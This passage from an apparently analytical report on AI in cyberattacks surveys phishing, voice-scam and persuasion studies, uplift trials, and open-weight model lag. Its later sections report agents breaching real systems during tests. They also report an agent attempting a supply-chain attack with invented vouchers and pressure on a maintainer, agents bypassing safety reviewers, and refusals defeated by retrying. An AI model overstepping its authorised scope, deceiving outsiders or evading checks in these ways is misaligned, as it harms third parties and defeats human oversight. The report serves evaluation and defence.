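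At Heiding and colleagues' 54% click rate, an automated email would bring in about $1.70 on average and cost under $0.09, including a minute of labour at the global average wage. At the 10% rate from the larger experiment, the same email would bring in $0.32. If only 0.6% of clicks also led to payment, the lowest rate Heiding and colleagues considered, it would bring in about $0.08 and lose money. They estimate that building the AI tool costs $16,120. To recover that cost, an attacker would have to target about 9,900 people at a 54% click rate, or about 69,000 at 10%. Whether automated phishing is profitable depends heavily on click rates, which vary widely between studies, and on the share of clicks that lead to payment, which nobody has measured.

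### What happens after the click

A click shows only that the recipient opened a web page, not that they typed in a password or that the password would have let anyone into the network. In both experiments, the link led to a harmless page about the study or the training, so participants never had to decide whether to trust a fake login page.

Suppose that one in ten of the 330 people who clicked had entered a password, and that a second login step, such as a code on a phone, had stopped nine in ten attempts to use those passwords. The attacker would have got into about three accounts. That might have been enough, depending on what those accounts could open and how well the university had separated its systems. Recipients might also have raised the alarm, but Czybik and colleagues didn't record reports to the security team, so their results don't show how soon the university would have noticed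 a campaign against thousands of its employees.

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) covers about 9,000 university employees over 11 months. Lateral phishing emails appear to come from inside the recipient's own organisation. The study records separately who opened an email, who clicked and who entered login details, so evaluators can see where an attack fails. For example, an email with a high click rate may lead to few stolen passwords if the page it links to is unconvincing.

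Emails also have to get past spam filters. Czybik and colleagues had the university exempt theirs from filtering so that click rates would measure employees' reactions. When they ran 3,949 of the emails through the university's filter, it flagged only one. The exemption therefore probably made little difference, but a filter might do better against a real campaign that reused sender names many times.

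### Recordings of scam calls

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,100 American adults, each of whom judged one recording or transcript of a scam. The five scenarios included a call about a credit card, a request for a donation and a call from a sister in distress. The researchers used several AI voice systems and compared some with human callers.

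Across all the scenarios, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply. The highest figure was 36%, for the distressed sister, whose voice the researchers made with voice-cloning software. Participants heard prepared recordings rather than live scam calls, risked no money, and had to imagine that the caller was their own sister.

People may act differently on a real call than they say they would. Some may be embarrassed to admit that a stranger could fool them, and others may agree to send money because they know the request isn't real. A live caller can also answer objections and keep the victim from hanging up, which a recording can't do. The 16.5% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

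*Hello, It's Me* (2021) shows how much the setting can matter. In an online survey, synthetic voices did not consistently fool people. But when participants joined what they thought was an ordinary interview, all 14 accepted the synthetic voice and did what the fake interviewer asked. They had a reason to trust the caller, and nobody had asked them to look for a fake. The sample was small, and an interviewer's requests are easier to agree to than a demand for money, but the result suggests that surveys can underestimate how often people would be deceived in practice.

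Heiding and colleagues also found that a caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than how human the voice sounded. An evaluation that measures only voice realism could therefore miss much of the danger. They estimate that human scam callers would lose money at American wages, while several of the AI systems would make a small profit. They conclude that the main risk now is cheap automation, not superhuman persuasion.

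### Better than champion debaters, at least in text

Researchers at AISI, Oxford and other institutions ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, to test whether AI can out-persuade unusually persuasive people (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system.

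The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. On average, they moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after two long practice sessions with the AI that had beaten them. Their persuasiveness didn't improve significantly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

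When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the speed and reply length of the coached debaters, it lost its lead and was exactly as persuasive as they were. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster.

This finding matters for fraud because a scammer posing as a colleague would arouse suspicion by answering each message within a second with 300 well-organised words. An AI impersonator would have to give up much of the advantage that the experiments measured. Even so, it might persuade people about as well as an elite debater, and a criminal could run thousands of copies.

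In the last experiment, which measured behaviour, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children. This is better evidence about fraud than a change of opinion, since scammers also try to get money from strangers. But the charity was real and worth supporting, so the AI didn't need to deceive anyone about where the money would go. A scammer has to maintain a false identity and often has to stop the victim from checking with a friend or a bank. The canvassers were also working in text, so people couldn't see or hear them as they would in the street. The experiments show that models can persuade people very effectively in writing, but they didn't measure how often models could persuade someone to hand over a password.

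### Simulated victims and AI judges

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use models to simulate the victims. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers gave GPT-4 a set of personality traits and asked it to react to phishing emails. An evaluator can repeat such a test thousands of times without harming anyone.

*From Trust to Compromise* (Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues, 2026) introduces PhishSim, a simulator in which an AI attacker builds rapport with a simulated victim over several messages. Earlier simulators covered only requests for personal information within the chat. PhishSim checks whether the victim then takes a step outside the chat, such as entering login details on a malicious site. This gives the evaluator a clear outcome that a program can score, like the flag in a security puzzle.

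But the victim is still software, and how easily it is deceived depends on the model and the instructions. A model trained to be helpful may comply too easily, while one trained extensively on scams may fall for fewer of them than most people would. A simulator like this can show whether one attack works better than another on the same simulated victim. To predict how many employees would fall for an attack, its designers would first have to show that it reproduces results from real people. They could give it the emails from the Braunschweig experiment and check whether it ranks the generic, automated and handwritten ones correctly, and whether simulated victims with long profiles click less.

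An even simpler method is to have an AI judge read a message and rate how convincing or suspicious it is, but different judges can give opposite answers. Heiding and colleagues asked two models to rate the 51 AI-written emails from their experiment. GPT-4o considered 15% of them suspicious, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet considered all of them suspicious. An evaluator would conclude that the emails were highly deceptive or harmless depending on which model they relied on. Claude's result is promising for spam filtering, but it poorly predicts what the recipients did, since more than half of the emails had got a click.

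Human ratings have a related weakness, because people who have to rate an email for suspicion read it more carefully than they would on a busy morning. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people rated emails with questions from the same guidelines that three AI judges had used. They found the AI-written spear-phishing emails less suspicious than real ones and, on average, less suspicious than harmless emails. Such ratings can help researchers choose which emails to test in the field, but they can't replace the field test.

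### The limits that research ethics imposes

Researchers normally explain a study to participants and ask for their consent, but participants in a phishing experiment can't be told exactly what to expect, because they would look out for it. Heiding and colleagues told their volunteers that they would receive "targeted marketing emails", but not that these would imitate phishing or that the researchers would track clicks. The university's ethics board approved this deception, and the researchers explained the study in full afterwards. But people who have signed up to receive emails in return for a gift card may be more willing than others to open them and click.

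The Braunschweig employees hadn't agreed to take part, because the security training was compulsory. The administration and the staff council insisted on warning them a week before the first emails went out. Czybik and colleagues cite another field experiment in which people who weren't warned clicked more often, so the Braunschweig click rates are probably too low. The two teams' precautions may therefore have biased their results in opposite directions, which is another reason not to compare 54% with 10% directly.

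The staff council also required anonymity so that the university couldn't punish anyone for clicking. Because the researchers couldn't record who had clicked, employees couldn't withdraw their data afterwards, and the researchers couldn't directly ask the people who clicked why they had been fooled. The researchers invited everyone who clicked to fill in a survey, but only 19 people completed it.

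Debriefing makes a test harder to repeat because it teaches people to recognise the deception. Evaluators who test a new model on the same employees a few months later will be testing more experienced targets. Two training exercises at Braunschweig in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, compared with 4.1% for the similar password-reset email in the later experiment. Training may explain the drop, although Czybik and colleagues note that holidays and unused accounts could also have contributed. To compare models fairly, evaluators need to test them at the same time on randomly chosen groups, which requires many more people.

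Some of the most effective scams are also the hardest to test ethically. Testing a fake call from a distressed sister would make participants believe that a relative was in danger, and an experiment that took people's savings would be a crime. Researchers therefore use milder requests or ask people what they would do, so their results are least reliable for the most harmful scams.

### Long-term trust, help desks and deception during an intrusion

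Most tests cover a single message or a short conversation, but some scammers spend weeks or months winning a victim's trust. In romance-baiting scams, they pose as a friend or romantic partner and eventually persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had been inside such operations, many of them victims of human trafficking forced to work there. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built trust, mostly by following scripts. Insiders reported that gangs already used language models widely.

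The researchers also ran a rare test of trust over several days. They told 22 participants that they would exchange messages with two people for a week, but one of the two was an AI agent. The participants trusted the agent more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operator, a difference of only about six people. The experiment shows that a model can pass as human and build trust for a week, but most of these scams last much longer, and the researchers didn't test the later stage, when the scammer takes the victim's savings.

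Help-desk impersonation has received even less attention. An attacker phones a company's IT support, pretends to be an employee who can't log in, and asks for a new password. The target is a trained worker with a procedure to follow, so the result depends on how strict the procedure is and how much the attacker knows about the employee. Surveys in which members of the public judge recordings can't measure this. A company could let evaluators test its help desk with a made-up employee account, so that a successful call would do no damage. The support staff would have to know that such tests might happen, which would probably make them more careful.

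Evaluators also know little about deception in the middle of an intrusion. An agent that has taken over an employee's mailbox can read old conversations and reply to one under the employee's name. It doesn't need to invent a plausible sender, and its message may concern a real invoice the recipient is expecting. But the agent would have to recognise that deceiving someone is its best option, choose the right person and use what it obtains before anyone becomes suspicious. Phishing experiments don't test these decisions because the researchers choose the targets and the method.

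Irregular's CyScenarioBench includes simulated employees, but they have the same weakness as other simulated victims. A more realistic test would put volunteers in a cyber range for a day and give them ordinary office work, with real colleagues to write to. Evaluators could warn them that an attack might occur, without saying when or how, and then check whether the agent used deception, whether the deception gave it access it couldn't have got otherwise, and whether anyone reported it. Such a test would need new volunteers for almost every run, so evaluators could do far fewer runs than on a range without people.

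## How much do models help human attackers?

Most cyber tests have the model work alone, but an attacker can also use it as an assistant. Evaluators use the term "uplift" for how much a model improves what a person can do. Capability uplift lets novices do what only experts could, while throughput uplift lets experts work faster or against more targets. Evaluators use the term "autonomy" when the model needs no human help.

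Developers and researchers don't always use "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that OpenAI used it in 2024 for the improvement of one model version over another, a comparison that doesn't involve a person.

### What tests of autonomous agents miss

Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model can do all but the fourth. On its own, the model gets stuck there, so a cyber range records three completed steps and no successful attack. But an expert who does the fourth step by hand can leave the other nine to the model. The range score makes the model look harmless, although it would save the expert most of the work.

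Calcalist reports on an experiment in which agents succeeded much less often without human direction, and each successful breach cost two to two and a half times as much. Some agents spread their efforts across many possible attacks, while others kept trying variations of a method that had already failed. Human researchers usually recognise sooner when an approach isn't working, so even occasional human direction can make an agent much more effective.

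Autonomous tests can also overstate how much a model would help a person. A novice using a chatbot may ask the wrong question, fail to notice a wrong answer, or give up when the model refuses, and so get little help from a model that scores well on its own.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish separate scores for people alone, the model alone, and people using the model. A biology study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), also included experts. With scores for all four groups, evaluators can see whether novices improve or worsen the model's results, and how close assisted novices come to experts.

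### How to design an uplift trial

The best way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial. Evaluators randomly assign participants to work with the model or, as a control group, without it. If participants chose their own group, the more ambitious or experienced ones might all choose the model, and their success would look like uplift. Evaluators can also measure participants' skill beforehand and randomise separately within each skill level, so the groups are well matched.

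The control group should have ordinary internet access, because real attackers have it. Otherwise the measured benefit of the model would include information that anyone can look up. Both groups need the same task and the same amount of time, and the task should resemble a real attack rather than a quiz about attacks.

Keeping AI away from the control group is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may consult a chatbot after hours. Either would improve the control group's results and make the uplift look smaller. The provider may also update the model during the trial, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version in advance.

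Evaluators then have to decide what to measure. In a hypothetical trial, 80 novices and 80 experts try to break into the same simulated company, and half of each group can use a model. Anyone who hasn't succeeded after eight hours has to stop.

| Group | Succeeded | Average time of those who succeeded | Hours worked per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices without the model | 4 of 40 | 6 hours | 78 |
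| Novices with the model | 12 of 40 | 6 hours | 25 |
| Experts without the model | 32 of 40 | 6 hours | 8 |
| Experts with the model | 32 of 40 | 2 hours | 4 |

With the model, the novices' success rate rises by 20 percentage points, but their average time stays the same. The experts succeed no more often but are three times as fast. An evaluator who measured only success rates or only times would miss the model's help to one of the two groups.

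The last column also counts the time of people who failed, all of whom worked the full eight hours. The experts' speed tripled, but their time per success in this column only halved, because eight of them still failed.

The novices' unchanged average time is misleading too. Of the twelve who succeeded with the model, four might have succeeded without it, and the model might have cut their time from six hours to three. The other eight, who would otherwise have failed, might have taken seven and a half hours. The average would still be six hours, even though the model halved the time for everyone who could already do the task.

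### Meta's study of Llama 3

Meta ran an early uplift study for *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of security tests that it applied to its Llama 3 models. Of the 62 Meta employees who took part, 31 were experts in offensive security and 31 had technical jobs or skills but no such expertise. Each spent an hour attacking a simulated target with the help of a search engine, then another hour with the largest Llama 3 model as well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports no significant uplift for either group.

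The study had no separate control group, because everyone worked first without the model and then with it. By the second hour, participants had some practice, which would make the model look more useful, but they may also have been tired, which would make it look less useful. Random assignment would have balanced out both effects. The "novices" had to know how to use a Linux command line, so the result doesn't apply to people without technical skills. An hour is also very little time to learn how to attack a network.

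### RAND's randomised trial

AISI commissioned a much better test from RAND, an American research organisation, to study attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Half had access to AI tools, and they used models including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as chatbots.

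Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. But most of the estimated effects on chain completion, and all of the differences in speed, were not statistically significant.

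The trial was small, so it is only weak evidence that novices benefit more than technical participants. If there were as many novices as technical participants and everyone tried the easiest chain, each of the four groups had about 39 people. The margin of error would then be around 20 points on the novices' 18-point gain, and about 30 points on the 13-point difference between the two gains.

If 30% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-percentage-point gain at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which would raise the number to about 190 per group.

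Completion rates for the two harder chains were even less informative about how much the models helped, because almost nobody completed them, with or without AI. The low rates do suggest that a 2025 chatbot could not turn a novice into a capable attacker in a day.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue. This would also matter outside the trial, because many potential attackers may give up before they learn enough to do damage.

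Safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with their developers' safeguards in place, and uplift might have been greater without them.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND then gave the challenges to AI agents in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a program stopped responding.

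This was not a controlled comparison. The researchers ran the agents themselves and describe no new participants or control group. The models were also newer and worked as agents instead of chatbots, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

Even so, almost all the participants failed to solve the harder challenges within eight hours, while the agents solved them all. No plausible flaw in the comparison could explain so large a difference, so the agents were much better at these tasks than the participants using chatbots.

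Sperisen and colleagues go further and conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. This is plausible, because starting an agent takes little skill. But the researchers knew that the challenges had solutions, and a real novice might stop a slow agent too early or not know what to do when it got stuck. A new trial could test the conclusion by giving agents to half of a group of novices.

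Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use what a different model had already done to a target, which saved time and money. They call this a piggy-back attack. It suggests that an agent could exploit the remains of an earlier intrusion if a company cleaned up badly, which would make it harder for investigators to tell who had done what. Because the second model didn't start from a clean system, its measured time and cost on that challenge were probably too low.

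The challenge systems were vulnerable and undefended. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that such tests may soon be saturated and that future ones should include active defenders, though they acknowledge that this would make tests more expensive and the results dependent on the defenders' skill. The agents' success shows that novices may be able to attack neglected systems, but without tests that include defenders, it doesn't show that they could get past a competent security team.

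### Why uplift trials go out of date

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, four months after it ended and about nine months after the release of the newest models in it. If AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time held over those nine months, the length of cyber task that models could complete on their own roughly quadrupled. The trial was already out of date when it appeared, because the agents that RAND later tested were available in April.

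Some of this delay is hard to avoid. Researchers have to recruit participants, get ethical approval, run the sessions and analyse the results. Using one model version throughout makes the comparison cleaner, but it also means participants never use a newer one. People also get better at using AI over time, so even repeating the trial with the same model might produce different results.

A biology trial went out of date in a similar way. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts from a 2025 trial in which novices attempted laboratory work, and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

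Evaluators could do something similar in cybersecurity by keeping the transcripts of a trial and putting the participants' questions to each new model. This would be quick and cheap and would show whether the advice had improved. But it can't show what the participants would have done with better advice, or which questions they would have asked next. Evaluators would still have to run another trial to find out whether people now succeed more often.

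### Do novices or skilled groups gain more?

People who expect novices to gain more can point to RAND's two studies and to records of misuse. According to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026), Anthropic concluded from its 832 banned accounts that AI can now perform work inside a compromised network for people who lack the skill to do it themselves. Risky accounts grew mostly among users who wanted help with activities such as lateral movement and stealing stored passwords. These records show what users asked for, but without a control group they can't show what those users would have managed without Claude.

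Others expect skilled groups to gain more. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on what states can achieve through cyberattacks, and that AI will ease that shortage. According to ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them*, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* made a similar forecast, that zero-day exploits would come from skilled groups able to adapt AI models or build their own. Both are predictions, not measurements of uplift, although the GTG-1002 campaign shows that at least one skilled group has used a model in its attacks.

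Hack The Box, a security training company, ran a 72-hour hacking competition called NeuroGrid with 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 that did not. Hack The Box reports that, among teams that tried at least one challenge, 73.3% of the AI-assisted teams solved one or more, compared with 46% of the others.

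Overall, AI-assisted teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was only 1.69, and the best human-only team solved more challenges than the best AI-assisted one. These results seem to show that weaker teams gain more from AI, but *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports almost the opposite conclusion from the same competition.

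The two accounts emphasise different measures. AI-assisted teams were slightly slower on average, but the best ones were several times faster than the best human-only teams. As in the invented trial, AI may have enabled teams to solve challenges they would otherwise have failed, and those late successes would raise the average time. The slower average therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI held weaker teams back.

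NeuroGrid also can't show how much a given team would gain from AI. Teams chose whether to compete with agents, so those that did may already have differed in skill from those that didn't. The rankings were based on results that AI had already affected, so a team of novices with a good agent could have ended up in the top 5%. To find out who gains most, the organisers would have had to measure skill before the competition and assign the agents at random.

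Whether novices or experts gain more can also depend on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 5% to 20% and experts' from 80% to 90%. The novices gain 15 points and succeed four times as often, while the experts gain only 10 points. But the experts' failure rate halves, from 20% to 10%, while the novices' falls only from 95% to 80%. Which comparison matters more again depends on whether the attacker has many possible victims or needs one in particular.

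The evidence is more consistent on what each group gains. Models seem to help novices complete fairly easy attacks they otherwise couldn't, and to help skilled teams work faster. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) also reports that AI has increased the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods that defenders already face. Gains in speed are harder to assess for the most skilled attackers, because RAND's trial didn't include them and a competition with fixed challenges is a poor substitute for an espionage operation.

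### How soon can attackers get the same models?

The developer of a closed model can limit how much it helps attackers by refusing requests, monitoring use and banning accounts. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do none of these things, and users can often remove the model's training to refuse. When AISI tested two open-weight models, one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

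In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five.

The cyber ranges showed a larger gap between open and closed models. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyber tasks. V4-Pro's lag on the range was therefore longer than AISI's headline estimate. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than narrow tasks, but they are more relevant to someone planning a whole attack.

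Open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 45 times as many attempts at such tasks with DeepSeek V4-Pro. That could provide considerable throughput uplift even if the model could do nothing new.

The NCSC has used AISI's estimates to predict when attackers will have open-weight models as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh as saying that open-weight models lag by four to six months and that models matching Astra will probably arrive during 2027. Astra was announced in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would mean January to April 2027. A ten-month lag, the longest AISI measured in 2025, would mean July.

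The exact lag therefore doesn't matter much to the prediction, as long as open-weight developers can keep up. AISI measured the lag against closed models released up to February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made large jumps. It warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps. Developers could also decide not to release their most capable models openly.

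With a skilled attacker's help, an open-weight model may match Astra before it can do so on its own. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stopped making progress. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the technical skill for the next step or had trouble with long-term planning. An experienced operator might be able to help with either.

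## Do models attack systems they were not told to attack?

Most cyber tests measure a model's capability, or what it can do when asked. The evaluators choose a target and the agent tries to break into it. To measure propensity, or what the model tends to do without being asked, they have to watch what the agent does to systems outside its assignment. Suppose an agent on a cyber range is told to get a bus company's payroll records but can't reach them. It might report that it failed, or it might attack the firm that supplies the company's software.

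A model's capability does not determine how often it attacks systems outside its assignment, and a very capable model may never do so. This propensity matters more as capability rises. A weak model may overstep constantly and achieve nothing, but an agent that can compromise a hardened network can do serious damage even if it rarely oversteps.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names two routes to severe cyber harm: a malicious user, or the model taking unauthorised actions without one. Banning suspicious customers doesn't prevent the second, which can also happen before release because developers run their models during training and testing.

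### Incidents during cyber tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment while working on ExploitGym, the large set of exploitation tasks. According to CyberScoop, they breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra was not involved and that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. The company paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its systems.

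The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had led to a breach, four at the same organisation (quoted in Willison, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

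A similar accident happened with OpenAI's models during an evaluation at Irregular (OpenAI, 2026). The evaluators told the models they had no internet access and gave them a fictional target whose name happened to match a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the simulation. This is weak evidence that models tend to overstep, because the model had reason to treat the site as its target.

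AISI's own incident is harder to explain as a mix-up. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some directed at real people. In the worst case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which compromises software to reach its users. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, invented several people to vouch for the code, and pressured the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files to strangers, and one left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

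Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. These counts are weak evidence for ranking the models, because the runs affected one another. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and Sol used a login token left by another developer's agent.

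### OpenAI's honeypot test

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI tested whether a model would attack the systems supporting a task instead of the task itself. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second flag in a supporting service that the agent had no permission to attack. Stealing this flag took about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems, so it was an easier option for an agent stuck on its assigned problem.

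OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted services in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. *Path to Astra* gives 56%, while Socket quotes the launch announcement as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. Astra never took the shortcut of attacking the planted services, although it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs.

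OpenAI says it did not train Astra on honeypots like these. Astra's training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the test was meant to check whether the effect of that training generalised. The result suggests that it did, at least to two planted services in puzzles of this kind. OpenAI warns against concluding that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

### AISI's simulated supply-chain test

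AISI built its test around the behaviour in its own incident. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which an agent is partway through a difficult cyber evaluation. Most begin with a summary of the agent's earlier attempts, all of which failed. The internet appears to be available, though nobody mentions it as part of the task. There is no real network, and another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, invents the result of every command, so the agent can't harm anyone.

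The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. In the runs that went furthest, Astra attempted a supply-chain attack, which nothing in the instructions had suggested. It found that the target used an open-source component, researched the component's maintainer and wrote malicious code. It then created a false identity and submitted the code to the maintainer, sometimes after sending harmless contributions to build trust.

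Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra attempted such attacks in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 attempted none, but AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. Souly and colleagues counted a run if the model tried to deliver its code to the project, even if the simulated maintainer blocked it. Many runs ended while the model was still trying to set up a false identity, so the rates would probably have been higher with more time.

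The comparison is slightly biased against Astra, because AISI included ten scenarios, out of 100, in which Astra had overstepped most often in early testing. But even if Astra had attacked in every run of those ten, its overall rate of 29.2% would imply a rate of about 21% in the other 90, still more than three times Sol's rate.

### Why Astra improved in one test and got worse in the other

The table compares the two models in AISI's test and four of OpenAI's.

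| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Attacking a planted service outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Blocked command | Trying to get around an automated safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Workplace barriers | Looking for a way around a warning or access limit | 64% | 19% |
| Message board | Following improper instructions from unknown agents | 52% | 0% |
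| Supply chain (AISI) | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outside project | 6.3% | 29.2% |

These results can differ without either OpenAI or AISI having made a mistake. A model's propensity to attack depends on the situation, and it can learn to respect one kind of boundary without learning to respect another. In the honeypot test, stealing the planted flag is recognisably cheating, which OpenAI's training penalises. In AISI's test, the agent harms an outsider while trying to solve the assigned problem. Astra may have learned not to cheat without learning that an outsider's software is off limits. Its written reasoning gives this some support, because it sometimes justified an attack by saying that nobody had forbidden it or that no other route remained.

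Sol's lower rate in AISI's test may also reflect a lack of skill. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, and a model that gets stuck early never reaches the stage that AISI counted. A more capable model with the same inclinations would reach that stage more often. Skill matters less in the honeypot test, where the forbidden flag was fairly easy to steal. Evaluators can partly separate skill from inclination by counting how often each model starts a forbidden attack, as well as how often it completes one.

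Each test also started from a known failure. Developers can train against such failures, so a good score may show only that they fixed the one tested. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that evaluators also need to spot failures no earlier model has shown, which AISI calls an open technical question.

### What had the evaluators authorised?

Evaluators can't call an action unauthorised unless they know what they authorised, and their instructions often leave this unclear. In AISI's incident, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. It didn't cover what they could do on the open internet, which AISI had let them access to download tools. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the permitted scope.

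Willison called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the disabled filters. He has a point about the test's design, and AISI has since promised tighter network controls and live monitoring. But an unclear prompt is a weaker excuse for inventing people to deceive a volunteer programmer than for opening an account with an outside service, which could be seen as similar to downloading a tool. A human security tester would hardly need a written rule against such deception. Agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

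AISI used its simulation to test how much the wording of the instructions mattered. In the ten scenarios where Astra had attacked most often, it attacked outside targets in 26 of 50 runs under the standard instructions. Souly and colleagues then added one line: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." With that line, Astra attacked outside targets in 4 of 49 runs. This small change prevented most of the attacks in these scenarios, but an 8% failure rate after an explicit prohibition is still high, and with only 49 runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

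Astra requested permission for a specific action in 82% of runs in those ten scenarios, whereas Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Nobody was there to answer, so the scaffold sent a standard message telling it to continue and use its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. This result is hard to interpret, because an employee who asked a manager a direct question and got that reply might also take it as a yes. A clearer test would include explicit refusals of some requests. Treating the standard message as permission would also matter in practice, since companies run agents overnight with nobody available to reply.

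### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it is being judged, which casts doubt on Astra's clean honeypot score. It may also behave worse because nobody seems to be at risk, which casts doubt on Astra's poor score in AISI's simulation.

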